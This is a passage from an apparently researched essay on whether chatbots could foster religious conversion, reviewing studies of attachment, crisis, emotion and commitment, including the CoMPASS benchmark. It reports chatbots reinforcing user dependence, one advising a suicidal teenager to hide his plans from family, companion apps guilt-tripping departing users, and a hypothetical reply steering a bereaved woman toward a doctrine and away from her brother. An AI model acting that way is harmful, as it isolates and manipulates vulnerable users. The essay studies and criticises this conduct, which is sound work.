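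There is more direct evidence, from one case, of a chatbot discouraging someone from turning to the people closest to him. A sixteen-year-old who had become isolated and dependent on a chatbot died by suicide, and his parents sued OpenAI in 2025. Singh and colleagues report that, according to an analysis of his transcripts, the chatbot had advised him not to tell his family about his plans. The case did not involve a conversion, and it does not show how often chatbots give such advice.

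These findings concern loneliness, dependence and distress. They don't show whether attachment to a chatbot leads users to adopt its moral or political views, because the trials did not measure changes in belief. A direct test would give some people a warm chatbot and others a cool one, have both express the same opinions with the same arguments, and compare the users' beliefs some months later. If the warm version changed more minds, the bond would be the likely reason.

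### CoMPASS

Researchers can more easily test whether chatbots encourage attachment in the first place. The CoMPASS benchmark, a standard test for comparing models, measures how models respond when a user gradually becomes attached to them. Psychologists call one-sided attachment of this kind, such as a viewer's attachment to a television presenter who doesn't know them, parasocial.

Singh and colleagues simulated the users in CoMPASS by having one language model, Claude Sonnet 4, play four characters, each of whom begins with an ordinary reason to talk. Jamie, a computer science student, wants help before a midterm exam, and Ray, a retired engineer who has recently lost his wife, makes small talk. As the conversation goes on, the character escalates by treating the chatbot as if it had a mind and a body (anthropomorphism), expressing affection for it (attachment), or handing over decisions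 to it and letting it replace other people (dependency). Some conversations combine all three, and control conversations have none.

Singh and colleagues tested eight models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, all available to consumers in April 2026. They ran each combination of character and condition five times on each model, for a total of 800 conversations of up to twelve exchanges. Two other models scored every reply from 0, for keeping a boundary, to 3, for actively reinforcing the attachment.

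When the simulated user escalated in all three ways at once, six of the eight models reinforced the attachment significantly more than in the control conversations. The increases ranged from about 0.24 points for GPT-5 to 0.85 for Gemini 3 Flash. The scores of the other two, both Claude models, barely changed. When the user escalated only in anthropomorphism or only in affection, all eight models reinforced the attachment somewhat more, at least according to the main judge.

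A Grok model told a simulated user who had become dependent on it to "come to me first" because this "saves time vs. chasing opinions". This reply is especially relevant to conversion because a recruiter might give the same advice to weaken a newcomer's ties to outsiders. Both judges gave the maximum score to this reply and to one from Gemini 3 Flash, which assured the widower, Ray, that he was never "gone" from its perspective.

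The size of these effects is much less certain than the ranking of the models. The main judge scored 52% of replies as 0, while the second judge did so for only 9%, so the second judge's scores differed less between normal and escalating conversations. According to the second judge, only four of the eight models reinforced attachment significantly more under combined pressure. In seven of 24 narrower comparisons, the judges disagreed about whether escalation made a model's replies better or worse. The gap between the best and worst models was about sevenfold according to one judge and 2.4-fold according to the other. But both ranked the models in almost the same order, with the Claude models lowest and the older Grok model highest.

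Models from the same company had more similar scores than models of similar size from different companies. Singh and colleagues infer that post-training, the later stage in which developers shape how a model behaves, matters more than size. This seems plausible, and it would mean that developers can reduce the problem.

CoMPASS does not show how real people would react. Its simulated users were instructed to keep escalating even when the chatbot discouraged them, and no human rater checked the scores. The instructions also forbade realisations, epiphanies and turning points, so the simulated users could not convert, whatever the chatbot wrote. The benchmark tests whether models welcome a bond and offer themselves as substitutes for other people, but it does not measure the user's beliefs. Its conversations of twelve exchanges may also be too short. In a single trial run of 36 exchanges, the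 older Grok model ended up calling the user "my beloved", but one run is weak evidence.

### How far a chatbot resembles a convert's friend

A chatbot is well suited to the early part of the process. Mormons had to be told to make friends first and talk about religion later, but conversations with a general-purpose chatbot tend to follow that order without any plan. A user might ask about a homework problem, then about a quarrel with a friend, and only months later about God. By then the chatbot has helped them hundreds of times. A human recruiter with a job and a family could not spend that much time with more than a few people.

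The second step, in which the other's approval starts to matter, is less clear. We usually care about a friend's approval partly because the friend could withdraw it. The woman in the strict church knows that her friends might cool towards her if she says she no longer believes. A chatbot that responds just as warmly whether its user becomes a Buddhist or an atheist gives no such reason to conform. Constant acceptance makes a chatbot easy to confide in, but it also removes much of the pressure to conform that human groups rely on.

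There are exceptions. Some models push back, and in CoMPASS, conversations with Claude Haiku 4.5 nearly always ended early because the model kept declining to play along. A designer could build a companion that seems hurt when the user disagrees or leaves, and one of the behaviours CoMPASS scores is distress at the end of a session. Users can also lose a chatbot when a company changes it. Singh and colleagues cite research on a Reddit community for people with AI partners, where some members grieved when a new version of the model replaced the old one. A companion that users could lose, and that seemed to care what they believed, would be much closer to a human friend.

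The biggest difference is that most chatbots have no creed to pass on. For Stark, conversion usually means bringing one's religious behaviour into line with that of one's friends, and a chatbot doesn't pray or go to meetings. *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* does cite scholars who argue that these systems can carry unstated theological or moral assumptions. Daily exposure to a slight bias might matter, but it is very different from the work of Miss Lee, who crossed an ocean to spread a doctrine. The two are much more alike when someone gives the chatbot a view to promote, or when the user already has a new view and wants someone to share it with.

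A chatbot also doesn't introduce users to other believers, although some users find communities on their own. The evidence from the doomsday group suggests that people whose only tie to a new belief is a chatbot are fairly likely to drop it. They wouldn't lose friends or relatives by giving it up, and nobody would notice if they did.

A chatbot and a human group could divide the work of converting someone, however. In Washington State, the Mormon friend built the relationship and hosted the meeting, and the missionaries taught the doctrine. A companion chatbot could take the friend's role by keeping a lonely person company for months and then suggesting a nearby meeting of an existing movement. The user would then have both the single bond that starts many conversions and the group that seems to sustain them.

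## Crisis and emotional arousal

People who explain conversion by emotion can be making either of two claims. The first is that a crisis, such as a bereavement or a divorce, leaves a person open to a new view of the world for months afterwards. A widow who calmly reads about Buddhism and converts would support only this claim. The second is that strong emotion during an encounter, such as terror at a sermon, itself changes the person's beliefs. This is the only claim that would be supported by a contented student who weeps at a revival meeting and leaves as a believer.

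### The Christchurch earthquake

The best evidence on crisis comes from a survey of New Zealanders taken before and after the earthquake that killed 185 people in Christchurch on 22 February 2011. In late 2009 and again in late 2011, the New Zealand Attitudes and Values Study asked the same national sample whether they identified with "a religion and/or spiritual group". Sibley and Bulbulia (2012), in *Faith after an Earthquake*, compared the two answers of 3,745 people. They call people who went from no to yes converts and people who went from yes to no apostates.

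This design avoids two problems that spoil most research on crisis. People gave their first answers before the earthquake, so faith they acquired later could not bias those answers. Temperament also doesn't determine who is hit by an earthquake, whereas people who divorce or lose their jobs may have differed from their neighbours beforehand.

Sibley and Bulbulia measured exposure by whether someone had lived in Canterbury, the region around Christchurch, in 2009, and separately by whether they later said the earthquakes had affected them personally.

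| | Canterbury (501 people) | Other regions (3,239) | Personally affected (801) | Not affected (2,915) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Became religious | 8.6% | 5.3% | 7.4% | 5.2% |
| Stopped being religious | 5.2% | 6.9% | 5.1% | 7.0% |
| Net change, in percentage points | +3.4 | −1.6 | +2.2 | −1.8 |

Both comparisons were statistically significant. It is fairer to compare only people who had no religion, since only they could take one up. Among them, 14.5% became religious in Canterbury, compared with 9.9% elsewhere. The earthquake seems to have raised the rate by about half, which is a large effect for a single event but small in absolute terms. At the rate seen elsewhere, the Canterbury sample would have had 29 converts instead of 43.

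These people were converts only in a very limited sense. Most religious participants were Christian, so some of the 43 may have been lapsed Anglicans who had started reporting a religious affiliation again. The study did not ask whether they had changed their minds about anything else, given anything up or made new friends, and the second questionnaire came less than a year after the disaster. Only 16.6% of the people invited in 2009 had answered, and 40% of those did not answer in 2011. If churches offered food, shelter and company after the earthquake, some of the new believers may have converted through social bonds, and the survey cannot separate this from a direct effect of the disaster.

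Participants also rated their satisfaction with their health from 0 to 10. Believers affected by the earthquake fared no better than non-believers, and people who found faith reported no clear benefit, although that result only just missed statistical significance. The only clear change was among people who lost their faith, whose ratings fell if the earthquake had affected them and otherwise held steady. Sibley and Bulbulia suggest that losing a faith may do harm even if having one does no particular good, but they accept that the people who suffered most may have lost both their health and their faith as a result. Only 41 of the apostates said the earthquake had affected them, so this evidence is much weaker than the finding on conversion.

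### What a comparison group changes

Most other studies of crisis start with converts and ask about their past. The best known is by the psychologist Chana Ullman, who interviewed converts to Orthodox Judaism, Catholicism, Hare Krishna and the Baha'i faith. *Spiritual Conversion* (Zinnbauer and Pargament, 1998) reports that about 80% of them recalled serious distress, including despair and fear of rejection, in the two years before they converted. This figure alone is weak evidence that distress leads to conversion, because many people who never convert have also had such periods. Snow and Phillips distrusted the tension described in the testimonies they studied for the same reason.

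*Cognitive and Emotional Antecedents of Religious Conversion* (Ullman, 1982) compared 40 converts with 30 people who had not converted. The converts remembered unhappier childhoods and worse relationships with their fathers, and emotional measures distinguished the groups better than measures of intellectual searching did. The comparison group makes the link between distress and conversion more credible, but the converts described their childhoods after converting, which may have affected what they remembered.

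Ullman's later book, *The Transformed Self* (1989), compares conversion to falling in love, though Ullman had expected to write about ideas. In the typical case, a person in turmoil becomes infatuated with a rabbi, a group of friends or a loving God, and adopts new beliefs along with the new relationship. On this account, crisis and affective bonds are parts of one process, because turmoil makes the bond so welcome. Converts do not always exaggerate the misery of their old lives, however. Ullman describes Ruth Ben-David Blau, a French Catholic who became an ultra-Orthodox Jew and seems to have understated her troubles, passing over most of what led her to leave Catholicism.

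Zinnbauer and Pargament used a stricter comparison, with 40 students who said they had undergone a spiritual conversion, 40 who had gradually become more religious and 50 who had not changed. All were Christians and none had changed denomination, so the converts fit only a broad definition of conversion that includes growing fervour. The students completed a checklist of stressful events in the six months before their change, or before the study if they had not changed, and rated how stressful life had felt.

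The three groups did not differ significantly in the events, but they did differ in how stressful they remembered life being. Converts averaged 32.0 on the scale, the gradual group 31.3 and the unchanged group 26.8. Perhaps the same events are more stressful for people who are about to change, which is close to what Lofland and Stark thought. Or people who have changed may look back on an ordinary term as a hard one. This second explanation is hard to dismiss, because both groups that had changed rated their former selves lower, and their present selves higher, than the unchanged students did.

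Without the gradual group, the study would have seemed to show that stress leads to conversion in particular.

Crisis is also rarely the only thing converts mention. *Religiosity and Mental Health* (Malinakova, Tavel and colleagues, 2020) surveyed 1,795 Czechs, only 60 of whom reported a conversion. Of these, 70% said a difficult life situation had contributed, but 75% mentioned a spiritual experience and 72% the example of other people. Similarly, according to *Seeing Conversion* (Kahn and Greene, 2004), the psychologist Lewis Rambo's model treats crisis as central to many conversions without giving it first place.

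### Attachment and sudden conversion

Some researchers look for the origins of this vulnerability in childhood. Attachment theory holds that children learn from their parents whether other people will comfort them when they are frightened. Children who don't expect comfort, or are never sure of it, are called insecurely attached. In *Religion as attachment*, Granqvist, Mikulincer and Shaver argue that believers' relationships with God meet the definition of an attachment. They also describe a "compensation" pathway to religion for people with a history of insecure attachment, in which God helps regulate distress that other people have not relieved.

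In *Religious conversion and perceived childhood attachment*, Granqvist and Kirkpatrick tested this idea with a meta-analysis that pooled 11 questionnaire studies from several countries, with 1,465 participants. Sudden conversion was associated with insecure childhood attachment, and gradual religious change with secure attachment. The effects were small to medium, so many securely attached people convert suddenly, and most insecurely attached people presumably never do.

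Pooling studies makes a result more precise, but it doesn't remove a flaw they all share, which is that participants were recalling their parents, often after a religious change that might have altered how they saw them. A convert who now believes in a perfect heavenly father may judge their own father more harshly. Kosarkova, Malinakova and colleagues (2020), in *Childhood Trauma Is Associated with the Spirituality of Non-Religious Respondents*, found that converts in the same Czech survey were more likely to report emotional abuse or emotional neglect in childhood, but no more likely to report physical or sexual abuse. This finding also relied on memory, and on the same 60 converts.

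Insecurity may explain how suddenly people change their beliefs better than it explains which beliefs they adopt. *Apostasy and Conversion* (Greenwald, Mikulincer and colleagues) studied 280 Israeli Jews who had either become religious or left religion. In both groups, those who were more anxious about attachment reported more sudden changes. If this is right, insecure people are prone to abrupt changes of allegiance, which could as easily lead them out of a movement as into one.

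The evidence for the first claim is moderate. Findings from the earthquake show that a crisis can make people somewhat more likely to adopt a religious identity. The studies of converts are consistent with this but add little support. None of this shows that a crisis is necessary for conversion.

### Sargant and the exhausted brain

William Sargant, a British psychiatrist, made the boldest version of the second claim in *Battle for the Mind* (1957). He started from Ivan Pavlov's observation that several of his dogs lost their trained responses after a flood trapped them in their Leningrad kennels in 1924. During the Second World War, Sargant gave traumatised soldiers drugs that made them relive their battles so violently that they collapsed, and many felt better afterwards. He later read the journal of John Wesley, the founder of Methodism, and thought he recognised the same sequence in preaching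 that terrified listeners with hell until some of them fell to the ground. Sargant believed that in this state of exhaustion old habits of thought weaken and the brain becomes highly suggestible, so the listener absorbs the promise of salvation that comes next. He thought that anger or excitement could have the same effect as fear, and that interrogators used the method to obtain political confessions.

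Nobody had shown that people who collapse from emotion will then believe whatever they hear, which left a large gap in Sargant's theory. A dog that no longer salivates at a signal has not changed its beliefs, and Sargant's soldiers recovered from their symptoms without converting to communism or Methodism. Ian Ramage's book *Battle for the Free Mind* (1967) disputed Sargant's reading of Wesley. Sociologists later attacked theories of this kind more broadly. Robbins, in *Constructing Cultist "Mind Control"*, sees the argument over coercive persuasion as a cover for a conflict between new movements and the institutions they threaten. That conflict may explain why the idea of mind control appealed to people, but it doesn't settle whether frightening someone makes them easier to persuade.

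Wesley is an awkward example for Sargant's theory. Unlike Whitefield, he kept his converts, and he did so by putting them in small classes that met every week. Sargant knew about the classes and thought they mattered. But if converts need months of weekly meetings to stay converted, the collapse can't have erased their earlier beliefs as completely as the theory implies.

The American Mental Health Foundation's *Psychotherapies, Part 2*, says that emotional arousal gives patients a reason to attempt change and makes it easier for them to change their attitudes. It adds that arousal intense enough to disorganise patients also makes them more dependent on the therapist. These claims are plausible, though they come from clinical experience and not from an experiment. They show why arousal isn't by itself a sign of manipulation, since a good therapist and a bad preacher may both make someone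 cry but differ in what they do next.

### Experiments on awe and unease

Psychologists can't ethically terrify volunteers to the point of collapse, but they can randomly assign people to feel a mild emotion and then ask what they believe. Valdesolo and Graham (2014), in *Awe, Uncertainty, and Agency Detection*, showed some participants clips of grand natural scenery and others clips that were amusing or dull. Those who felt awe reported more belief that God or some other supernatural force controls events. They also tolerated uncertainty less well, which seemed to explain the effect, since awe leaves people with something they can't take in and a purposeful agent is one way to make sense of it.

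Van Cappellen and Saroglou (2012), in *Awe Activates Religious and Spiritual Feelings and Behavioral Intentions*, found that the effect of awe depended on how religious or spiritual participants already were. This suggests that awe is more likely to deepen a faith than to cause conversion in Lofland and Stark's narrower sense of replacing one faith with another.

*Randomness, Attributions of Arousal, and Belief in God* (Kay, Moscovitch and Laurin, 2010) comes closest to isolating the effect of emotional arousal. Students swallowed a harmless pill, and some were told that it might make them anxious. Reminders of randomness then increased belief in supernatural control, except among students who could blame the pill for any unease. So the reminders increased belief only when students took their discomfort to be about the world. The study was small, and the result needs to be repeated on a much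 larger scale before anyone relies on it.

Because participants were randomly assigned to feel different emotions, these experiments show that an emotion can cause a small change in a rating of belief within a few minutes. None followed people for months, and no participant converted to a new religion. The evidence on conversion itself fits a more modest role for emotion, in which it makes a belief attractive for a while and other influences, mainly other people, determine whether the belief lasts. Much of the emotion in conversion stories probably accompanies the change or follows from it, as when someone weeps because they have just concluded that God has forgiven them.

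### Relief after joining

The American psychiatrist Marc Galanter thought the important emotion was relief. In his account, people who feel close to a cohesive group become less distressed, and this relief rewards them for conforming. If they drift away, the distress returns and pushes them back. Part of this idea appears much earlier in the work of Edwin Starbuck, who studied young evangelicals around 1900 and thought conversion shortened the brooding of adolescence (recounted in Barrett, 2014, *Longitudinal study of religious and spiritual transformation in adolescents attending Young Life*).

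*The "relief effect"* (1978) reports a fall in neurotic symptoms among people who had joined a religious sect, and argues that evolution may have favoured people who felt better in groups. In *The "Moonies"*, a survey of 237 members of the Unification Church, members recalled much more distress before conversion than they now felt, but their well-being was still below that of people of the same age and sex outside the church. They may have started out even lower, but they may also have misremembered their earlier distress, or people who felt no relief may have left before the survey.

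The Czech survey also does not fit easily with the idea that conversion simply relieves distress. Converts' odds of a high score for psychological distress were 2.7 times those of firmly non-religious people. The excess was concentrated among converts who felt that God was distant, while those who felt close to God did not differ significantly in overall distress. This is consistent with the relationship bringing the relief, but distress may equally make it harder to feel close to anyone.

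Galanter (2010), in *Spirituality in Psychiatry*, describes a study of a sect in which members' improved mood correlated more strongly with suspicion of outsiders than with closeness to one another. The finding is only correlational, but if it holds up, someone can feel much better while losing trust in everyone who might question the new view, and a change in whom one trusts is one of the markers of conversion.

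Relief better explains why people stay in a group than why they first believe, since most of it comes after they join. But a group may start to comfort people on their first visit, so relief can also play a part in first belief. Galanter's book on cults describes Janice, an eighteen-year-old who took her problems to a counsellor at a festival of the Divine Light Mission, a Hindu-oriented movement. Galanter uses the episode to show how such groups can change a person's thinking on a single occasion. Many people now take their problems to a chatbot in a similar way.

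### People in crisis who use chatbots

In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of the people who used ChatGPT in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. It put possible signs of psychosis or mania at 0.07% and signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT at 0.15%. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so the first estimate corresponds to roughly 1.2 million people a week. OpenAI warned that such conversations are hard to detect and count because they are so rare. Anthropic, which counted conversations rather than users, had reported that June that people sought emotional support, advice on personal matters or companionship in 2.9% of conversations with its Claude models.

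Neither figure separately counts people in the kind of crisis that matters for conversion. OpenAI's first estimate would exclude a man whose wife has left him unless he was also suicidal, while Anthropic's would group him with people who wanted advice about a job interview. The share of users who are bereaved, divorced or bankrupt is presumably much larger than 0.15%, but how much larger is unknown.

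Laboratories mostly judge a model's replies to these users on safety. OpenAI recruited more than 170 clinicians to help improve ChatGPT's replies, and reported that in difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, an updated GPT-5 gave 52% fewer undesirable answers than the older GPT-4o. In automated tests on more than 1,000 such conversations, OpenAI scored the new version as following its guidelines 91% of the time, up from 77% for the previous GPT-5. OpenAI trained the model and wrote both the guidelines and the tests. These were designed to catch replies that encourage self-harm or dependence on the chatbot, so a reply that gently told a desperate person to accept a particular creed might pass.

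*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas et al., 2025) examined how popular companion apps responded when users said goodbye. In more than a third of cases, the app replied with a manipulative message, such as one that made the user feel guilty for leaving or hinted at something they would miss. In experiments, such messages kept people talking for longer, partly because they were annoyed or curious. Chatbots can therefore use guilt to hold someone's attention, but these findings do not show whether they can use it to change someone's beliefs, and annoyance seems unlikely to help.

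Less is known about fear and awe. Chatbots can describe hell or the size of the universe as vividly as a user likes, but the awe experiments used films, and text on a phone may affect people less. A chatbot also lacks the crowd that surrounded Wesley's listeners, but it can fit its words to what a particular person dreads or hopes for, which a preacher addressing a crowd could not do. Transcripts from users with delusions do contain claims that the users have cosmic importance, but these usually built up over long conversations. A fair test would give people the same religious or political arguments in a plain version and in versions written to evoke fear, guilt or awe, then measure their beliefs a month later.

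### Whether comfort lowers the risk

If a crisis opens people to conversion, shortening the crisis should lower the risk, and chatbots may well do this. In *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, Heinz and colleagues (2025) assigned 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a risk of eating disorders either to a chatbot called Therabot or to a waiting list. After four weeks, symptoms of depression had fallen by about half on average among depressed participants who used Therabot, much more than among those on the waiting list. The researchers had designed Therabot for therapy and staff monitored its messages, so an ordinary assistant may help less. Anthropic found that users' language became slightly more positive during supportive conversations with Claude, but it could not tell whether the improvement lasted afterward.

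A chatbot can also give people in crisis a different way to understand their problems. The people in Lofland and Stark's study who saw their problems in psychiatric terms never converted. A chatbot that identifies panic attacks as panic attacks, explains how clinicians treat them and suggests seeing a doctor offers the kind of explanation that seems to have protected those people. It is available at three in the morning, when the alternative might be a stranger's video about spiritual warfare. For most users in most crises, this protective effect is probably the larger one.

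Galanter's work suggests the opposite. If people become attached to whoever relieves their distress, a chatbot that calms someone every night also gains their trust and gratitude. Most chatbots don't promote a creed, so this gratitude usually has little effect on the user's beliefs. But when the same source offers both comfort and doctrine, the comfort may also lead the user to convert.

### A bereaved user

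Suppose Nadia, who is not religious, lost her mother seven weeks ago. Late one night she tells a chatbot that she smelled her mother's perfume in the hall, and asks whether it means something.

A supportive reply would offer Nadia condolences and tell her that many bereaved people see, hear or smell the person they have lost. It would add that this is usually not a sign of illness, and that some people understand it as memory and others as a visit. It might ask what her mother was like, whether Nadia is sleeping and whether she has told anyone else about the perfume. It could mention her brother, if she has talked about him before, or a local bereavement group. If she wanted to know what Catholics or Buddhists believe about the dead, it would explain those beliefs without saying which one will stop the pain.

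Another reply might tell Nadia, just as warmly, that the perfume was her mother trying to reach her, and that she hurts so much because she has closed herself to the spirit world. It might say that the grief will lift if she learns to open herself by practicing for ten minutes a night, and that her brother may not be ready to hear about this yet.

The second reply explains Nadia's grief by a doctrine, makes relief depend on accepting it, and gives her a reason not to consult the person most likely to object. It also adds a little guilt by suggesting that her mother is waiting and Nadia is the obstacle. Both replies might help her sleep, so a researcher who measured only her mood the next morning could not tell them apart, and might even prefer the second.

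Not every case is this clear. If Nadia were a practising Catholic and asked for a prayer for the dead, giving her one would support her within the faith she already holds. If she asked whether her mother still exists somewhere, the chatbot would have to say that people disagree in order to be honest, which may feel cold at midnight. And it would not be wrong to mention a bereavement group that meets in a church hall, even though the people she meets there could lead her to a new faith.

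Smith and Stewart (2011) describe a woman whose grief over her mother's recent death helped draw her to an Australian spiritualist group, where members took turns passing on messages from the dead. She left more than a year later because it had become clear that she would never speak to her mother herself, although others seemed to reach their dead. A chatbot need not fail in that way. If Nadia asked for messages in her mother's voice and the model complied, she could receive them every night for as long as she liked.

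## Public commitment and costly action

Nadia could receive messages in her mother's voice every night without anyone else knowing. Religious groups, by contrast, usually ask newcomers to say or do something in front of other people, and psychologists have several explanations for why this might make a belief harder to give up.

Suppose a man tells a church meeting that God has saved him from drink. If he has doubts the next morning, they conflict with what he said, and he can end the discomfort by dropping them. This explanation comes from cognitive dissonance theory, which the psychologist Leon Festinger set out in 1957. In Daryl Bem's self-perception theory, which doesn't rely on discomfort, the man infers from his own speech that he must be a believer, much as a stranger in the audience would. People he likes would also think him fickle if he took back what he said. And if he has since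 given up his drinking friends, admitting a mistake would mean that he lost them for nothing.

Reputation matters only if someone else knows what a person said. Dissonance and self-perception could affect that person just as much if they had written the same words in a diary or typed them to a chatbot.

### Judging lines and displaying signs

*A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment* (Deutsch and Gerard, 1955) compared private and public commitment. It asked 101 students at New York University which of three lines matched a fourth. On 12 of every 18 cards, three other people appeared to agree on an answer that was plainly wrong. Some students faced these people, who were working for the experimenters. Others sat behind partitions and saw faked answers light up on a panel. Some students also wrote down their own answers before learning the others'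 answers. The table gives the average number of times, out of a possible 24, that students went along with a wrong answer.

| What students did beforehand | Anonymous | Face to face |
|---|---|---|
| Wrote nothing | 5.92 | 7.08 |
| Wrote on a pad and erased it after each card | 3.90 | not tested |
| Wrote on an unsigned sheet that nobody collected | 1.37 | 1.67 |
| Wrote on a signed sheet and handed it in | 1.38 | 2.52 |

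Even a note that only the student would see cut errors by a third. The unsigned sheet worked as well as the signed one although nobody collected it, which is harder to explain. Deutsch and Gerard guessed that students who wrote in ink felt that someone might still read what they had written. Each of these groups had only 11 to 13 students, so the smaller differences could easily be due to chance.

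The students had committed to their own first judgment, which was usually correct, so commitment helped them resist influence. Commitment might also protect a new belief once a convert has announced it, but until then it should protect the old belief just as well.

A small commitment can also lead to a larger one. In *Compliance without Pressure* (1966), Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser asked Californian householders to put up a large, ugly sign about safe driving in front of their homes. Only 17% of those who had received no earlier request agreed. The researchers had asked another group two weeks earlier to display a three-inch sign reading "Be a Safe Driver", and nearly all had said yes. Of this group, 76% agreed to the large sign. An earlier small request on an unrelated subject, such as keeping California beautiful, raised agreement to nearly half.

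The textbook chapter *Compliance* explains the result by self-perception. Someone who agrees to display the small sign comes to think of herself as a person who supports such causes, which would also explain why the two requests could concern different subjects. But Freedman and Fraser measured what people agreed to do, not whether they cared more about road safety afterwards. Later meta-analyses found a much smaller average effect than the jump from 17% to 76%.

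### The 2024 replication

According to FORRT's *Cognitive Dissonance*, many dissonance researchers held for decades that acting against a belief changes it only if people feel they chose to act. A student who is ordered to praise an unpopular policy can blame the order, but a volunteer has no such excuse. In 1983, Robert Croyle and Joel Cooper found a very large effect of this kind in a study with ten students per group.

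Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024) tested the claim on a much larger scale in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, with 4,898 participants at 39 laboratories in 19 countries. Most laboratories asked two groups of students to write arguments for raising their own tuition fees. Experimenters told one group to begin, but reminded the other that they could refuse and had them sign a form. A third group, also free to refuse, served as a comparison and suggested other policies for the university to look into.

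Being free to refuse made almost no difference. On a scale from 1 to 9, students who had a choice rated the fee increase 2.60 after writing the arguments, and students without one rated it 2.66. The comparison group rated it 2.14. Writing the arguments therefore raised ratings by about half a point, but the writers still firmly opposed paying more.

Discomfort does not seem to have caused the change in opinion. Students who argued against their own view felt more conflicted than the comparison group, as the theory predicts, but the most conflicted among them ended up liking the policy least. Vaidis and colleagues say the straightforward reading is still that acting inconsistently changed the students' opinions, as Festinger first proposed. They can't rule out that the students persuaded themselves by coming up with reasons, but note that self-persuasion would not require the discomfort the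 students reported.

Eddie and Cindy Harmon-Jones, who defend the theory in *Cognitive Dissonance and Journalism* (2026), argue that the test was unfair because students without a choice still felt moderately free to refuse, which made the two groups too alike. They add that in two reanalyses of the data, students who felt freer changed their attitudes more. Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024), in *When Replication Fails*, reply that nine earlier studies reported the expected effect although their "low choice" groups had felt even freer. They also suggest that students with strong opinions may both feel less free and change their minds less, which would produce the same correlation. They agree that failing to replicate one procedure does not disprove the theory.

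In the replication, people who wrote arguments for a view came to like it slightly better, whether or not they had chosen to write them. For conversion, this result matters more than the failure to replicate the effect of choice. The replication did not measure whether the change lasted until the following week.

### The dispute over *When Prophecy Fails*

The theory's most famous illustration has fared worse. In *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter described the followers of Dorothy Martin, a housewife near Chicago. Martin believed that aliens had warned her of a great flood on 21 December 1954 and would rescue her group by flying saucer. The researchers and their paid observers posed as believers to join the group. According to the book, when no saucer came, the most committed members kept their faith and began seeking converts, which they had hardly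 done before.

*Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"* (Kelly, 2025) uses Festinger's newly unsealed papers to argue that this account is false and that its authors knew it. Martin had claimed since April 1954 that aliens wanted her to spread the news. Charles Laughead, a doctor and her most important follower, wrote to more than fifty editors and publishers that August. Some of Kelly's other examples are weaker because they date from 18 and 19 December, after a first saucer had failed to arrive, so the original authors could count them as responses to disappointment. That explanation does not fit Martin's claims or Laughead's letters, which came months earlier.

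The papers also show how much the researchers interfered. Members revered Riecken as "Brother Henry". On the night the saucers failed to come, he belittled Martin's attempt to explain their absence, then went outside and begged Laughead to help him with his doubts. Laughead, who had just lost his job for promoting the prophecy, answered, "I've cut every bridge," and, "I can't afford to doubt." Riecken went back in and announced that his doubts had gone. Martin brightened and wrote the message the book is famous for, that the group's goodness had persuaded God to call off the flood.

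Laughead described the cost he had already paid as a reason to go on believing, in almost the theory's own terms. But he said this just after a man he revered had pleaded with him for reassurance, and there is little sign that the belief lasted. Martin told a UFO magazine in 1955 that she had not really expected the saucers to pick her up physically, and none of the 24 volumes of teachings her followers later published defends the prophecy. Kelly found no formal recantation by Laughead, so in his case the evidence is only his silence. Martin and Laughead both went on believing in messages from aliens, as they had before they met, so people can evidently drop a failed prediction and keep the view of the world that produced it.

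The Harmon-Joneses, responding to a New Yorker article on the controversy, say that the theory never predicted that belief would always intensify or stay intense forever, and that it rests on thousands of later experiments. One of their examples is a 1975 study in which Christians who accepted an article denying that Jesus was the son of God then believed in his divinity more strongly. But those Christians were not assigned to accept the article, so they may have differed from the others to begin with. A commenter on the forum post *Debunking When Prophecy Fails* argues that Festinger's team responded to a failed prediction by campaigning for their theory, just as the theory says people do, though ambition would explain their conduct equally well.

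These replies are a better defense of the theory than of the book. Kelly also cites studies of other groups whose predictions failed, including Jehovah's Witnesses, who became less active in seeking converts afterwards. Commitment may delay people in giving up a refuted belief, but it doesn't seem to stop them. Most moral and religious views are never tested this clearly, though, because they don't include a dated prediction.

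### Testimony, baptism and recruiting

Religious groups rarely rely on a single declaration. Missionaries of the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints ask people to read a passage, then pray about it, come to a service and eventually accept baptism. This resembles the sequence of requests Freedman and Fraser used. When junior leaders in Nichiren Shoshu went out recruiting, they took along newcomers who were still learning to chant.

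These practices probably work in different ways. To give a testimony, a newcomer has to argue for the faith from her own life, which is a more personal version of the students' essays. Baptism marks the change on a specific date, in front of witnesses. A recruiter has to answer the same objections repeatedly, and her old acquaintances learn what she now believes.

People who volunteer to testify mostly believe already, which makes the effect of testifying hard to isolate. In a 1959 experiment, Elliot Aronson and Judson Mills avoided this problem by randomly choosing which of 63 college women had to read obscene words aloud to a man before joining a discussion group. The discussion turned out to be extremely dull, but these women rated the group more highly than those who had got in easily did. The usual explanation, given in the Association for Psychological Science's *Members in the Media*,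 is that people who have suffered to join a group look for its good points and overlook its bad ones.

A few minutes of embarrassment are very different from leaving a job or a marriage. *Cults, Conscripts, and College Boys*, a commentary on the 2024 replication, therefore turns to research on military conscription and fraternity hazing, where people make real sacrifices. Richard Sosis and Eric Bressler (2003) instead compared whole communities. They studied 83 American communes, most from the nineteenth century, and found that religious communes that demanded more sacrifices lasted longer. They did not find the same pattern among secular communes. If sacrifice strengthened every kind of belief, demanding secular communes should have lasted longer too, so sacrifice may work only in combination with something that religion supplied. Strict communes may also have deterred half-hearted people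 from joining.

### Statements and small steps

A chatbot can easily ask for commitments. Suppose a man has been talking to one about a strict form of religion. It might ask him to sum up what he now believes in a sentence, suggest five minutes of prayer, and ask the next day how it went. A week later it might suggest that he pour away his wine, and then that he tell his sister. None of these requests is sinister by itself, and a good therapist or teacher also asks people to sum up and try things out. The concern is that each step makes the next seem natural, and that he may never consider where they are leading.

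Some evidence suggests that this technique works when a machine uses it. *AI-based Chatbots in Customer Service and Their Effects on User Compliance* (2021), by Martin Adam, Michael Wessel and Alexander Benlian, reports an online experiment with 153 people. Participants were more likely to give a chatbot feedback on its service if they had first agreed to a smaller request. However, filling in a feedback form takes little effort and does not affect a person's identity.

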